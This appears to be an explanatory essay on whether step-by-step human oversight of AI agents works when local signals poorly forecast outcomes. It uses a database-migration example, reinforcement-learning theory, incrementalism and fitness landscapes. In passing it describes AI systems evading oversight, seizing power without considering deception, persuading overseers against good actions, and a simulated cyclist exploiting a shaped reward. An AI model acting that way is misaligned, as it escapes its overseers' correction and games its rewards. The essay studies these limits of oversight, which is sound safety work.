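# Does step-by-step human oversight need a predictable environment?

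## Step-by-step oversight and the argument that it needs predictability

Step-by-step oversight of an AI system means judging its actions one at a time, either to train it or to permit, correct or stop it while it works. The alternative is to judge only the finished result. The choice matters most for AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that carry out long tasks by issuing a command, reading the output and issuing another. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on such agents, cites measurements in which the length of task that leading models can complete grows roughly exponentially from one generation to the next. Overseers therefore have more and more steps to judge, and they wait longer to learn whether their judgements were good.

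If the effects of an early choice stay hidden until the end of the task, a person's approval of that choice may be little more than a formality. One could therefore argue that step-by-step oversight works only in predictable settings.

### A migration in forty steps

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, and the job takes forty steps. At step 3 the agent lists the old tables. At step 9 it chooses how the new database will store text. At step 22 it copies the records, at step 31 it points the company's website at the new database, and at step 40 it deletes the old one. Each step is one action. After each step, the environment (here the databases, servers and network) responds, and a person can look at what happened. The full sequence of actions and responses in one attempt is called a trajectory, or run.

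The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. That rule may involve chance, so a language model in exactly the same situation may copy all the records at once on Monday and in batches on Tuesday.

The overseer is whoever judges the steps, say an engineer at the company. At step 9 she can see the command, the agent's stated reason for it, the passing tests and perhaps the agent's stated confidence. These are local signals, things an overseer can observe at or near one step. The outcome is how the whole task ends, judged by what she wanted, which is every customer's record intact and a working website. The outcome can be bad even when nearly every local signal is good. Suppose the text setting at step 9 corrupts accented letters without causing an error. The tests pass because nobody put an accent in the test data. The damaged names are copied over at step 22, the old database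 is deleted at step 40, and the problem is noticed only weeks later, when the invoices go out.

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion, and its horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Here, a good "outcome" requires slightly more than meeting such a criterion, since the migration with the mangled names would still pass a check that the new database has as many rows as the old one.

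### Feedback in training and approval at work

The engineer can use her judgement of a step in two ways. During training, she can score individual steps, and the training procedure then makes the agent more likely to take steps like those she scored highly. Researchers call this method "process supervision". Once the agent is at work, she can review each action before it takes effect and approve it, change it or stop the run.

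The stakes are a good deal higher at work than in training. A training score is one among thousands, so her random slips partly cancel out (her consistent blind spots do not), and the practice runs can use a copy of the data. An approval at work is a single decision about the real database. She also usually has to approve or reject one proposal at work, whereas in training she may compare several possible actions.

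Judging only the final result is much easier for her. She lets the agent finish on a practice copy, inspects the new database and marks the run as a pass or a fail. In training, this is called outcome supervision. She doesn't need to judge step 9, but a single mark gives her little information about the forty steps. Suppose each step is sound with probability 0.98, independently of the rest, and any unsound step spoils the migration. Then about 45% of runs succeed (0.98^40 ≈ 0.446). A failed run contains only 1.4 unsound steps on average, so the "fail" also applies to 38 or 39 sound steps.

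Across the literature they survey, Chen and colleagues find that signals from the final result alone grow less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded by creating denser, step-level signals, for instance with process reward models, which score intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues also warn that if the step-level signals developers use for training and for evaluation share a wrong assumption about what counts as progress, the evaluation may not expose the mistake.

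### Q-value, advantage and AUROC

Whether a step "forecasts the outcome" is vague until someone puts numbers on it. Three quantities do most of that work.

A run gets a reward of 1 if the migration ends well and 0 if it does not. At step 22 the agent could copy the records all at once, or in batches with a check after each. Suppose we restart from this exact point a hundred times with each choice and let the same agent finish the job. If 60 of the all-at-once runs and 90 of the batched runs end well, the two actions have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.9. In general, the Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following a particular policy from then on. The same action can therefore have a different Q-value under a different policy. A more careful agent that compares the old and new records before deleting anything might fix many of the all-at-once copies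 that would otherwise fail, raising that Q-value from 0.6 to 0.85.

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value in that state, where the average weights each action by how often the policy chooses it. If the agent copies in one go 80% of the time and in batches 20% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so the one-go copy has an advantage of −0.06 and the batched copy an advantage of +0.24. Unlike the Q-value, which describes how well the run is likely to go from here, the advantage describes how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour at this point.

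AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a warning signal separates failures from successes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose that at step 10, three failed runs have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful runs have 0.5 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so a signal can have a high AUROC even if its stated probabilities are very inaccurate.

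A pooled AUROC can make a signal look better than it is. Suppose one of ten runs of an easy task fails, and nine of ten runs of a hard task fail. A monitor that assigns a risk of 0.2 to every easy run and 0.8 to every hard run has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty runs, although it has detected only which task is hard. Within-task AUROC, which compares failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, is 0.5 for this monitor.

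### The argument in four premises

With these terms the suspicion about hidden effects becomes an argument:

1. Oversight aims at a good outcome of the whole task.
2. At each step the overseer has only local signals to go on.
3. Where local signals do not forecast the outcome, her approvals cannot separate good steps from bad ones.
4. Later steps cannot make good a mistaken approval.

Therefore step-by-step oversight works only where local signals forecast outcomes.

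Premise 1 excludes other reasons a company might have for approvals, such as keeping a record of who authorised what. Premise 2 is consistent with the engineer having experience. She uses that experience to interpret the command and the test results, but they are still what she has to interpret.

A numerical example illustrates premise 3. Suppose the agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are sound and 20 would spoil the migration, and the engineer approves every action that passes its tests. If sound and harmful actions both pass 90% of the time, she approves 72 sound actions and 18 harmful ones. Harmful actions make up 20% of what she approves, the same share as in the agent's proposals, so her review has not helped separate harmful actions from sound ones. If the tests are informative, and 78 of the 80 sound actions pass but only 4 of the 20 harmful ones do, the harmful share of what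 she approves falls to about 5%.

That is a large improvement, but over forty approvals in a row, the chance that no harmful action gets through is still only about 14%. If premise 4 holds, the other 86% of runs end badly. Fewer do if the agent or the engineer can repair some mistakes later. How good the local signals have to be therefore depends heavily on how much later steps can repair.

The conclusion states only a necessary condition. The premises don't establish that good signals are sufficient, since a tired engineer can see an informative warning and still approve the step. The conclusion is also worded as all-or-nothing, although the accuracy of forecasts and the success of oversight are both matters of degree.

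### Where the worry comes from

Worries about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) usually concern systems much more capable than their overseers. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) considers an overseer who can read an AI's thoughts and watches for a plan to kill people. She may find no such plan because the AI has none, yet people could still die as a side effect of something else it is building. The post compares this with the Hawaii chaff flower, which went extinct because people were building nearby and gave it little thought. To raise the alarm in time, the overseer would have to work out for herself the consequences of a presumably very complicated plan.

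Commenters under the post disagreed about how bad this is. Buck thought an AI that seizes power without ever thinking about deceiving its operators was much less likely than one that does think about it. He suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people will be happy with the results of the action it has just proposed. johnswentworth replied that nobody knows how to train a system to answer such a question according to what its own model of the world contains, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. He added that the question doesn't rule out effects that people would hate but never notice, and that an overseer facing something cleverer than herself doesn't know what else to ask. William_S proposed rewarding the AI for criticisms that convince people they would regret an action, which would in effect give the overseer a new local signal, but granted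 that the AI might then talk people out of good actions as well.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists reasons to expect catastrophe, makes the stronger claim that people cannot tell from a very capable AI's outputs whether the consequences will be good, because the outputs take effect through a real world that people only partly understand. Yudkowsky regards this problem as inseparable from the AI's usefulness. A plan that people could not have made themselves draws on facts they do not know, and an AI whose every effect in a domain they could trace in advance would be much weaker than they are in that domain. Both writers are concerned with human extinction. The four-premise argument has the same structure as their worry but applies at any scale, down to the text setting at step 9.

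Scholars of government had a version of this dispute decades earlier, and the best-known of them drew the opposite conclusion. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. The administrator could list every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, from abolishing all prices to removing all public controls. Lindblom held that this method is practicable only for very simple problems. In practice, administrators settle for a modest aim such as level prices, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and return to the question repeatedly. He called this method "successive limited comparisons", and it became known as incrementalism.

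So for Lindblom the inability to foresee the whole was a reason to proceed in small steps. *Assessing incrementalism*, a 2011 article in the journal *Policy and Society*, traces the grounds he gave over several decades. He argued that small changes have more predictable consequences, and that policy-makers who neglect some consequence will hear about it because every important interest has a watchdog. He also argued that a decision-maker who moves in small steps "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly", which comes close to denying premise 4. A definition he wrote with Robert Dahl in 1953 also allows large changes, provided that people know roughly as much about their consequences as they do about those of existing reality. On this reading, small steps were mainly a way to keep consequences foreseeable.

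The early critics Yehezkel Dror and Amitai Etzioni worried that Lindblom was endorsing a conservative, piecemeal way of governing, and Dror argued that innovative policy could not rely on it. A more damaging objection for step-by-step oversight is that even small decisions can become hard to reverse. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that Lindblom conflated remedying a decision with reversing it. In one of his own examples, a traffic engineer introduces a series of one-way streets to relieve congestion. Even decisions of that size soon gain supporters, whom anyone trying to undo them must deal with. Lindblom also believed that small steps add up to large changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that going back stays easy.

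Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, proposed four conditions under which muddling through, or incrementalism, becomes less useful for coping with uncertainty, and used them to explain why some organisations in complex environments turn to centralisation and planning instead. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that the term no longer refers to a distinct approach to policy-making, though its main components are still in use: searching for options close to the current position, adapting through repeated trials and dividing the thinking among many people.

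### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Lindblom and the alignment writers can draw opposite morals partly because "unpredictable" covers several different situations.

An environment can be unpredictable because it is random. Suppose the network connection drops during one copy in fifty, and nothing in the environment indicates in advance which copy it will be. The engineer can't predict how a single run will go, but she may know the odds exactly, and therefore the Q-value of each action.

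The environment may instead be sensitive to small differences. Everything follows fixed rules, but a tiny change at one step grows into a large change at the end. For example, when two customers edit their records a few milliseconds apart, the order can determine whether the copy is consistent or an error enters and spreads to every dependent table. Someone with fine enough measurements could forecast the result. Chaotic systems, in which such differences grow exponentially, are the standard case. The small difference can also be in the action itself, as when moving one setting by one notch makes a good configuration useless.

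Alternatively, this particular overseer may be unable to understand the situation. The text setting at step 9 involved no chance or delicate timing, and a database specialist might have spotted the flaw at a glance. MIRI gives an extreme example in which someone from the thirteenth century sees the correct design of an air conditioner and still doesn't understand why cold air comes out. This kind of unpredictability depends on the overseer as much as on the environment. It also depends on the agent, since an agent that explains its settings candidly is easier to understand than one that does not. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, leogao distinguished an AI that foresees a harmful side effect and does not care from an AI that does not foresee it. Getting the AI to reveal what it knows would help the overseer only in the first case.

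Randomness, sensitivity to small changes, and the engineer's own lack of knowledge can look identical to her. In each case, thirty out of a hundred steps that seem the same to her end in failure. With a saved copy of the system, she could replay exactly the same commands from exactly the same starting point. If the outcomes still vary, the environment is random. If exact replays agree but a trivial change at the start leads to a different outcome, the environment is sensitive. If a colleague who knows databases can look at the same screen and pick out most of the thirty failures, the engineer lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

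## Forecasting the outcome and ranking the next action

According to premise 3, the engineer's approvals cannot separate good steps from bad ones if local signals do not forecast the outcome. This confuses forecasting the outcome with ranking the next action. To forecast, she has to judge how likely the migration is to end well, but to choose between copying the records all at once and copying them in batches, she only has to know which action has the higher Q-value. She would make the same choice with values of 0.06 and 0.09 as with 0.6 and 0.9.

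Comparing two options is usually easier than estimating their values. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on choosing among designs by simulation, gives the example of holding two identical-looking boxes, one in each hand. Almost anyone can tell which is heavier, even when the difference is slight, but most people would struggle to say by how much. Similarly, as the number n of noisy simulations grows, the chance of putting two options in the wrong order falls exponentially, while the error in an estimated value shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

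### A match of 101 rounds

Suppose the player who wins most of 101 rounds wins the match. In each round, the player chooses between two actions. The better one wins the round 55% of the time and the worse one 45%, regardless of earlier rounds.

If a coin chooses the player's action in every round except round 1, then round 1 decides the match only when the other hundred rounds split 50–50, which happens about 8% of the time. The better action in round 1 is ten percentage points more likely to win the round than the worse one, so it raises the chance of winning the match by 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, from 49.6% to 50.4%. The choice of action therefore barely predicts who wins the match, with an AUROC of 0.504. Even the result of round 1 has an AUROC of only 0.54.

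Yet a player who always takes the better action wins about 84% of matches, and one who always takes the worse action wins 16%, because the small advantages add up. When one policy replaces another, the change in expected reward equals the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy and averaged over the runs the new policy produces. Here the gain over coin-tossing is 34 percentage points, the sum of 101 advantages that average a third of a point each.

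The overseer does not have to be very reliable. If she picks the better action in only four rounds out of five, the player wins 53% of rounds and about 73% of matches.

She can learn which action is better by watching rounds. After a hundred rounds with each action, the better one is ahead about 92% of the time. If she saw only who won each match, with coins deciding the other hundred rounds, she would need about 16,000 matches with each opening action to be equally sure. In both cases, the chance of ranking the actions wrongly is at most e^(−nΔ²), where n is the number of observations of each action and Δ is the gap between the two. For match results the gap is only 0.008, so this bound falls very slowly as n grows.

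So premise 3 is false as stated. A round's result barely predicts the outcome of the match, yet an overseer who counts round results can still tell good actions from bad ones, because the rounds do not interact and only the rounds won decide the match. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a paper on training teams of language models, states the general condition. If a step's score always ranks two actions in the same order as their Q-values under the best possible policy, then taking the highest-scoring action at every step is optimal. The proof is short. Showing that a score meets the condition is harder, and the paper assumes that its own test-based scores do.

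Ranking the agent's proposals is also not enough to decide whether to continue at all. For that, the engineer has to estimate the chance of success. Suppose a successful migration gains the company 1 unit of value and a failed one loses it 4. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the migration succeeds 60% of the time with one way of copying the records and 70% with the other, the second is better, but the engineer should stop the run. She faces this decision whenever she can refuse an action outright.

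### A combination lock

A lock with four ten-digit dials opens only when all four digits are correct. An overseer watching someone turn the dials has no grounds to approve or reject any single digit, because three correct digits look the same as none. She learns something only from complete attempts, and there are 10,000 possible combinations.

The possible first digits can technically be ranked. If the other dials are turned at random, the lock opens once in a thousand attempts with the right first digit and never with a wrong one, so their Q-values are 0.001 and 0. But detecting this difference takes on the order of a thousand attempts per digit, and each additional dial multiplies that number by ten. In the match, by contrast, every round provides evidence about the ranking.

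### The effective horizon

Most tasks fall between the match and the lock. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a way to measure where a given task falls. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, works impressively in some environments and fails completely in others. The usual algorithms explore more or less at random, which in theory can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

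If a policy picks every action at random with equal probability, an action's Q-value is its average reward when all later actions are random. A greedy player who always takes the action with the highest of these values can still choose well, even though random play is very different from good play. An action that leaves many ways to succeed often scores well under random play and is also the best action for an expert.

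This can fail. Suppose keeping the old text setting leads to a half-successful migration, worth 0.5 whatever the agent does afterwards. The new setting leads to a perfect migration, worth 1, if the agent converts the stored names next, and to a worthless one otherwise. With ten possible next actions, random play gives the new setting a value of 0.1, so the greedy player keeps the old one. Looking further ahead before playing at random fixes this. If the player tries every pair of actions, the pair "new setting, convert names" scores 1, so the player chooses the new setting. Some environments need a lookahead of two steps, and others need three or more. Laidlaw and colleagues call this number k.

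Their algorithm GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) puts this into practice in an environment without randomness:

1. From the starting point, try every possible sequence of k actions, and finish each one at random m times.
2. Average the rewards for each sequence, and keep the first action of the best one.
3. Start again, replay the actions kept so far, and choose the next action in the same way, until the task ends.

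In a task with T steps and A possible actions at each step, there are T choices to make. Each choice requires A^k sequences, m runs per sequence and T steps per run, so the total is T²A^k·m steps. Writing m as a power of A turns this into T²A^H, where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of H at which GORP finds the best policy at least half the time. It therefore depends on both how far ahead one must look and how many random completions are needed to tell actions apart.

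In the worst case, an algorithm has to try nearly all A^T sequences, a number exponential in the full length of the task. The number of trials GORP needs is exponential only in H. For a task like the lock, with a single rewarded sequence, H is about as large as T, so GORP has no advantage. If every correct action earns a point, H is close to 1, apart from a term that grows only slowly with T.

H stays just as small even if all those points are awarded together at the end. A delayed result is therefore not an obstacle by itself, as long as each good action still raises the average final score. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three possible actions, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case bound for that stretch is about 10^25 steps, but two standard algorithms solved it in under 1.5 million steps.

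### The BRIDGE environments

To compare this theory with practice, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a benchmark of generated games called Procgen and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every reachable state in each environment, in some cases tens of millions, to calculate the Q-values exactly.

Greedy choice on the random policy's Q-values was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). In those 15, a few steps of lookahead followed by greedy choice would also have worked. PPO failed in 24 environments where greedy choice was optimal. Even when the Q-values rank the actions correctly, the differences between them may be too small to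 detect, as with the lock.

In tasks where PPO succeeded, a bound calculated from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. The effective horizon also predicted whether PPO would succeed at all, with an AUROC of 0.92. These are strong results for a theoretical quantity, but they come from games and gridworlds, with tasks cut off after 10 to 200 steps. Nobody can calculate the effective horizon of a real database migration this way, because the calculation requires a complete list of the states the migration could reach.

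The ranking is often still useful when the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, gave the BRIDGE environments "sticky" actions, so that every step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action whatever the player chose. In more than half of the altered environments, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. GORP solved only 26 of the 155 because it learns a fixed list of actions and relies on returning to exactly the same states. A new algorithm, SQIRL, which estimates the values with a neural network, solved 69, while PPO solved 96. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that PPO and DQN, the two standard algorithms, both solved, and none where both failed.

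This is good evidence that an environment can be random and still allow a useful ranking of actions. But the effective horizon can be long even when the task is easy, as in the 101-round match. For random environments, its definition uses the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. In the match, the gap is smallest when the player has lost the first 50 rounds and must win all of the remaining 51. The gap there is 0.1 × 0.5^50, which gives an effective horizon of about 108, longer than the match itself, even though that score almost never occurs. Ranking may therefore still work when the effective horizon is long, although a short one is a reason to expect that it will.

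### Later tests with language models

All of this work dates from 2023 and concerns programs that mostly learned from scratch. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of the same kind for language models. It considers a model that writes a solution to a mathematics problem one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gets a reward only if the answer is right. A token's Q-value is the probability of reaching a right answer if every later token is chosen at random. If that is above zero, at least one right answer is still within reach. A model that starts from a solvable problem and always picks the token with the highest Q-value will always have such a token available, so it finishes with a right answer.

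The proof relies on there being no randomness between the model's choices and on each solution being either right or wrong. The text-setting example above, in which a half-success was worth 0.5, shows how partial rewards can break the result.

The theorem also doesn't make the values easy to estimate. If a solution needs ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, random writing produces them on average once in 10^50 attempts. He and colleagues' practical algorithm, ROVER, therefore samples its solutions from the model being trained and derives the Q-values from the model's own probabilities. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks to 48.4%, compared with 41.1% for the best competing method. This result supports the algorithm, but it hardly tests whether values from purely random writing would be useful.

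Research on language models also gives reason for caution about the claim that ranking is easier than forecasting. PPO usually comes with a value network, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from a half-finished solution. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such networks on mathematics problems and found that they barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of solving the problem, so a network could learn a fair amount about which solutions were going well without learning which step to take. Letting the model complete the half-finished solution several times and averaging the results worked better. This method consistently beat standard PPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

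Agents that act in an environment have been studied less, but a recent experiment comes close to the question. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models shop in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has at most 15 steps to buy a product matching an instruction. At points where an agent could click on either of two products, the researchers ran 40 continuations from each click and used the average reward as its Q-value. They then trained a linear readout to predict the better click from the model's internal activations. The readout was right in 80–84% of cases, while the models preferred the better product in only 49–55%, which is close to chance.

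There was usually a usable ranking of actions at a single step, and a fairly simple readout could detect it even when the agent acted against it. When Luo and colleagues used the readout to nudge one model's choices, its average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. An overseer with access to the model's internals could in principle use the same signal, though she might not need it for shopping, where matching the words of the instruction to the product description was already a strong guide. The tasks were short and the models fairly small, and the experiment did not measure an effective horizon.

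Agents trained only on final results tend to do worse on longer tasks. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained this way succeeded at 76.7% of simulated household chores that need at most four steps, but at only 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Length is an imperfect guide, however. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the noise in such training depends on the policy and the runs it produces, and does not grow by any universal factor with the number of steps. Two tasks of the same length may therefore differ in how noisy the training is.

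### Rewards for progress

If a task, like the lock, gives no feedback on partial progress, rewarding the agent for visible progress can supply it, but can also teach the wrong behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an early experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

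Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When an action leads from state s to state s′, add to the ordinary reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the agent is rewarded for every rise in potential and penalized for every fall, so these rewards and penalties cancel out if it returns to the state where it started.

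To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. If the potential of every final state is set to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The same cancellation applies from any later state s and turns each Q-value Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This shift is the same for every action available in s, so their ranking does not change. The argument does not depend on the potential being accurate, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that even an incorrect potential preserves the ordering of policies.

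Ordinary praise for a good step does not have this form. Suppose the engineer gives a bonus of 0.3 whenever the agent builds a rehearsal copy of the new database. A plan with a rehearsal succeeds 60% of the time, but in this particular system a plan without one succeeds 80% of the time. With the bonus, the worse plan scores 0.9 and the better one 0.8. If the 0.3 were a potential, the agent would lose it again by the end of the run, and the scores would return to 0.6 and 0.8. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without the potential form changes the best policy in some environments.

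The result matters for current practice because developers now let language models write the step rewards. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that two well-known systems of this kind, Text2Reward and Eureka, use rewards of a general form, so bad output from the language model can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that a reward for every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of the task, and that even a one-time bonus can change which runs the agent prefers.

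The most useful potential is the optimal value V*(s), the expected reward from state s if the agent plays perfectly from there on. With γ = 1, the expected immediate reward for an action becomes Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q* is the Q-value under perfect later play. This is zero for the best action and negative for all others. If the two ways of copying the records are the only options, and they lead to success 60% and 90% of the time under perfect later play, their expected immediate rewards are −0.3 and 0. An agent that looks only one step ahead, and an overseer who looks only at that step's reward, would both choose the best action.

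But knowing V* requires having already solved the task. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) call this a circular problem and instead use the agent's current estimate of the value, which they update during training. This sped up learning across a suite of Atari games.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, apply a similar idea to language-model agents. In one of their examples, two runs fail at heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. At the closed cabinet, one agent opens it but makes a mistake later, while the other issues a useless command to go to the cabinet where it already is. Both actions look equally bad if each is judged only by the result of its own run. PGPO gives each situation a potential equal to the average result of all the runs that passed through it, and credits each action with the change in potential. Opening the cabinet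 then scores higher, because some runs that passed through the open cabinet succeeded. If no run ever succeeds, all the potentials are zero and the method can't distinguish better actions from worse ones.

A learner that adds up rewards over whole runs, and can try as many runs as it needs, ends up with the right policy under any potential, but someone who judges one step at a time is safe only if the potential ranks the actions correctly. An engineer who likes fast copying will approve the all-at-once copy, and because she judges only that step, later rewards don't cancel her error. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives these extra rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial guess at the Q-values, which enough experience will override.

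### A guarantee for greedy choice

Greedy choice also comes with a guarantee when returns diminish. Suppose the engineer can run only two of three tests on the new database. Test A catches faults 1, 2, 3 and 4, test B catches 1, 2 and 5, and test C catches 3, 4 and 6. If she chooses greedily, she takes A first because it catches the most, then either of the others, and catches five faults in total, while B and C together would have caught all six.

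The number of faults caught is submodular, which means that adding a test to a collection catches at least as many additional faults as adding it to a larger collection that contains the first. In symbols, if S is part of S′ and x is not in S′, then f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′). If f is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when an item is added, then choosing k items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total for k items.

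At any point, adding all k items of the best collection would close the whole gap between the current total and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total, which is below 1/e. If the overseer is somewhat inaccurate, but each item she picks gains at least half as much as the best available one, the same argument guarantees about 39% of the best total.

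When returns diminish, she needs only a fair idea of what each item adds now, not a forecast of the final total. But this condition is demanding. The lock doesn't meet it at all, because a correct digit adds nothing until the other three are in place. Many steps of the migration don't meet it either. Copying the records is worth little until the website uses the copy, and pointing the website at an empty database is worse than doing nothing. Diminishing returns are more plausible for work such as choosing tests or gathering evidence, where the items partly replace one another. When steps depend on one another, greedy choice can end in a local optimum.

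### Practice runs and the real database

The effective horizon and the shaping theorem both describe algorithms that can retry a task many times, but the engineer can run the migration only once. To plan the forty-step migration with five options at each step, no extra lookahead and a hundred random completions per option, GORP would need 40 × 5 × 100 = 20,000 complete runs.

Even in a simulation, this kind of ranking requires returning to the middle of a task. Kazemnejad and colleagues can feed a half-finished solution back into the model because it is only text. They note that most reinforcement-learning environments cannot be restarted from an intermediate state. A company can, at some expense, save a copy of its database before step 22 and try both ways of copying the records, but it cannot return customers to the point before they received their invoices.

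Random completions would be pointless on a real system because nearly all of them would end in a wreck. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for this by replacing the random policy with a trained one, which can shorten the effective horizon considerably. The ranking then depends on which policy completes the task. *$V_0$* (2026), a paper on predicting the success of language models, describes a small model that almost always fails a mathematics problem after the same opening steps from which a larger model almost always succeeds. If the engineer judges a step by how she would continue from it, she may approve one that the agent can't follow up.

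However, the engineer can generalise, meaning she can reuse in one situation what worked in a similar one. The effective horizon ignores this ability, as its inventors acknowledge. If she has carried out thirty migrations, she made her trials on those and may recognise at once that copying in batches is safer. Her ranking then depends on how closely the old jobs resemble the new one. If none of the thirty databases contained an accented name, she has learned nothing from them about the text setting at step 9.

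## Rugged landscapes and approval of small improvements

An engineer who approves only changes that improve the new database can reach a point where every change the agent could make next would make it worse. She then rejects them all, even though a much better arrangement is a few changes away. This can happen even if she tries each change on a copy of the system and measures its effect exactly, because she doesn't learn how useful it would be in combination with changes that nobody has made yet.

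In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as movement across a fitness landscape. Each point on the landscape is a possible genotype, similar genotypes lie close together, and the height of a point is the reproductive success of organisms with that genotype. A population climbs through small genetic changes until all of them lead downhill. It is then at a local optimum, which may be far below the highest peak. The same description applies to any set of options that people can score and alter one piece at a time, including the settings of a database. A landscape is rugged if small changes often alter the score sharply, so that it has many local peaks.

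### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model, which generates landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. An option has N parts, each with two possible settings, so there are 2^N options. Each part contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the option's score is the average of the N contributions. A part's contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other parts, such as the next K parts around a ring. The model draws a random contribution for each of the 2^(K+1) combinations of these settings.

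If K = 0, the better setting for each part doesn't depend on the other parts. With ten parts, about five start out wrong, and an overseer who approves every improvement reaches the best option after about five approvals, whatever order the agent proposes them in.

If K is larger, changing one part redraws K + 1 of the N contributions and leaves the rest alone. The correlation between the scores of two neighbouring options is the share left alone:

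1 − (K + 1)/N.

For N = 10 this is 0.9 when K = 0, 0.8 when K = 1, 0.4 when K = 5 and zero when K = 9.

In that last case, K = N − 1, an option's score is independent of its neighbours' scores. An option is a local optimum if it beats all N of its neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1). With ten parts, that is about 93 peaks among 1,024 options. A typical peak is fairly good because, as the best of eleven random draws, it beats about eleven-twelfths of the options that are not its neighbours. But about 84 options are better, and an overseer who approves only improvements that change one part will never leave the peak to reach them.

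K is only a rough guide to ruggedness, because rearranging which parts interact can change the number of peaks more than tenfold for the same N and K. Parts can also interact without creating several peaks. If one setting of each part is always better than the other, even by varying amounts, there is a single peak and approving improvements leads to it. There can be several peaks only if some change helps in one context and hurts in another. Without such reversals, as in the match of 101 rounds, the overseer only has to know which setting of each part is better.

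### Three settings that have to match

Suppose the database, the website and the billing program each store text in either the old format (0) or the new one (1). The score is the share of test customers whose names come out right everywhere. With all three on the old format, 000, the score is 0.6 because the old format loses accents. Changing any one of the three creates a mismatch and lowers the score to 0.4, and changing any two lowers it to 0.3. With all three on the new format, 111, every name is right and the score is 1.0.

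An engineer who starts at 000 and approves only improvements stays there, because each of the three possible changes lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4. She judges all three changes correctly. If she starts with one program on the new format, the only improvement is to change it back, which also leaves her at 000.

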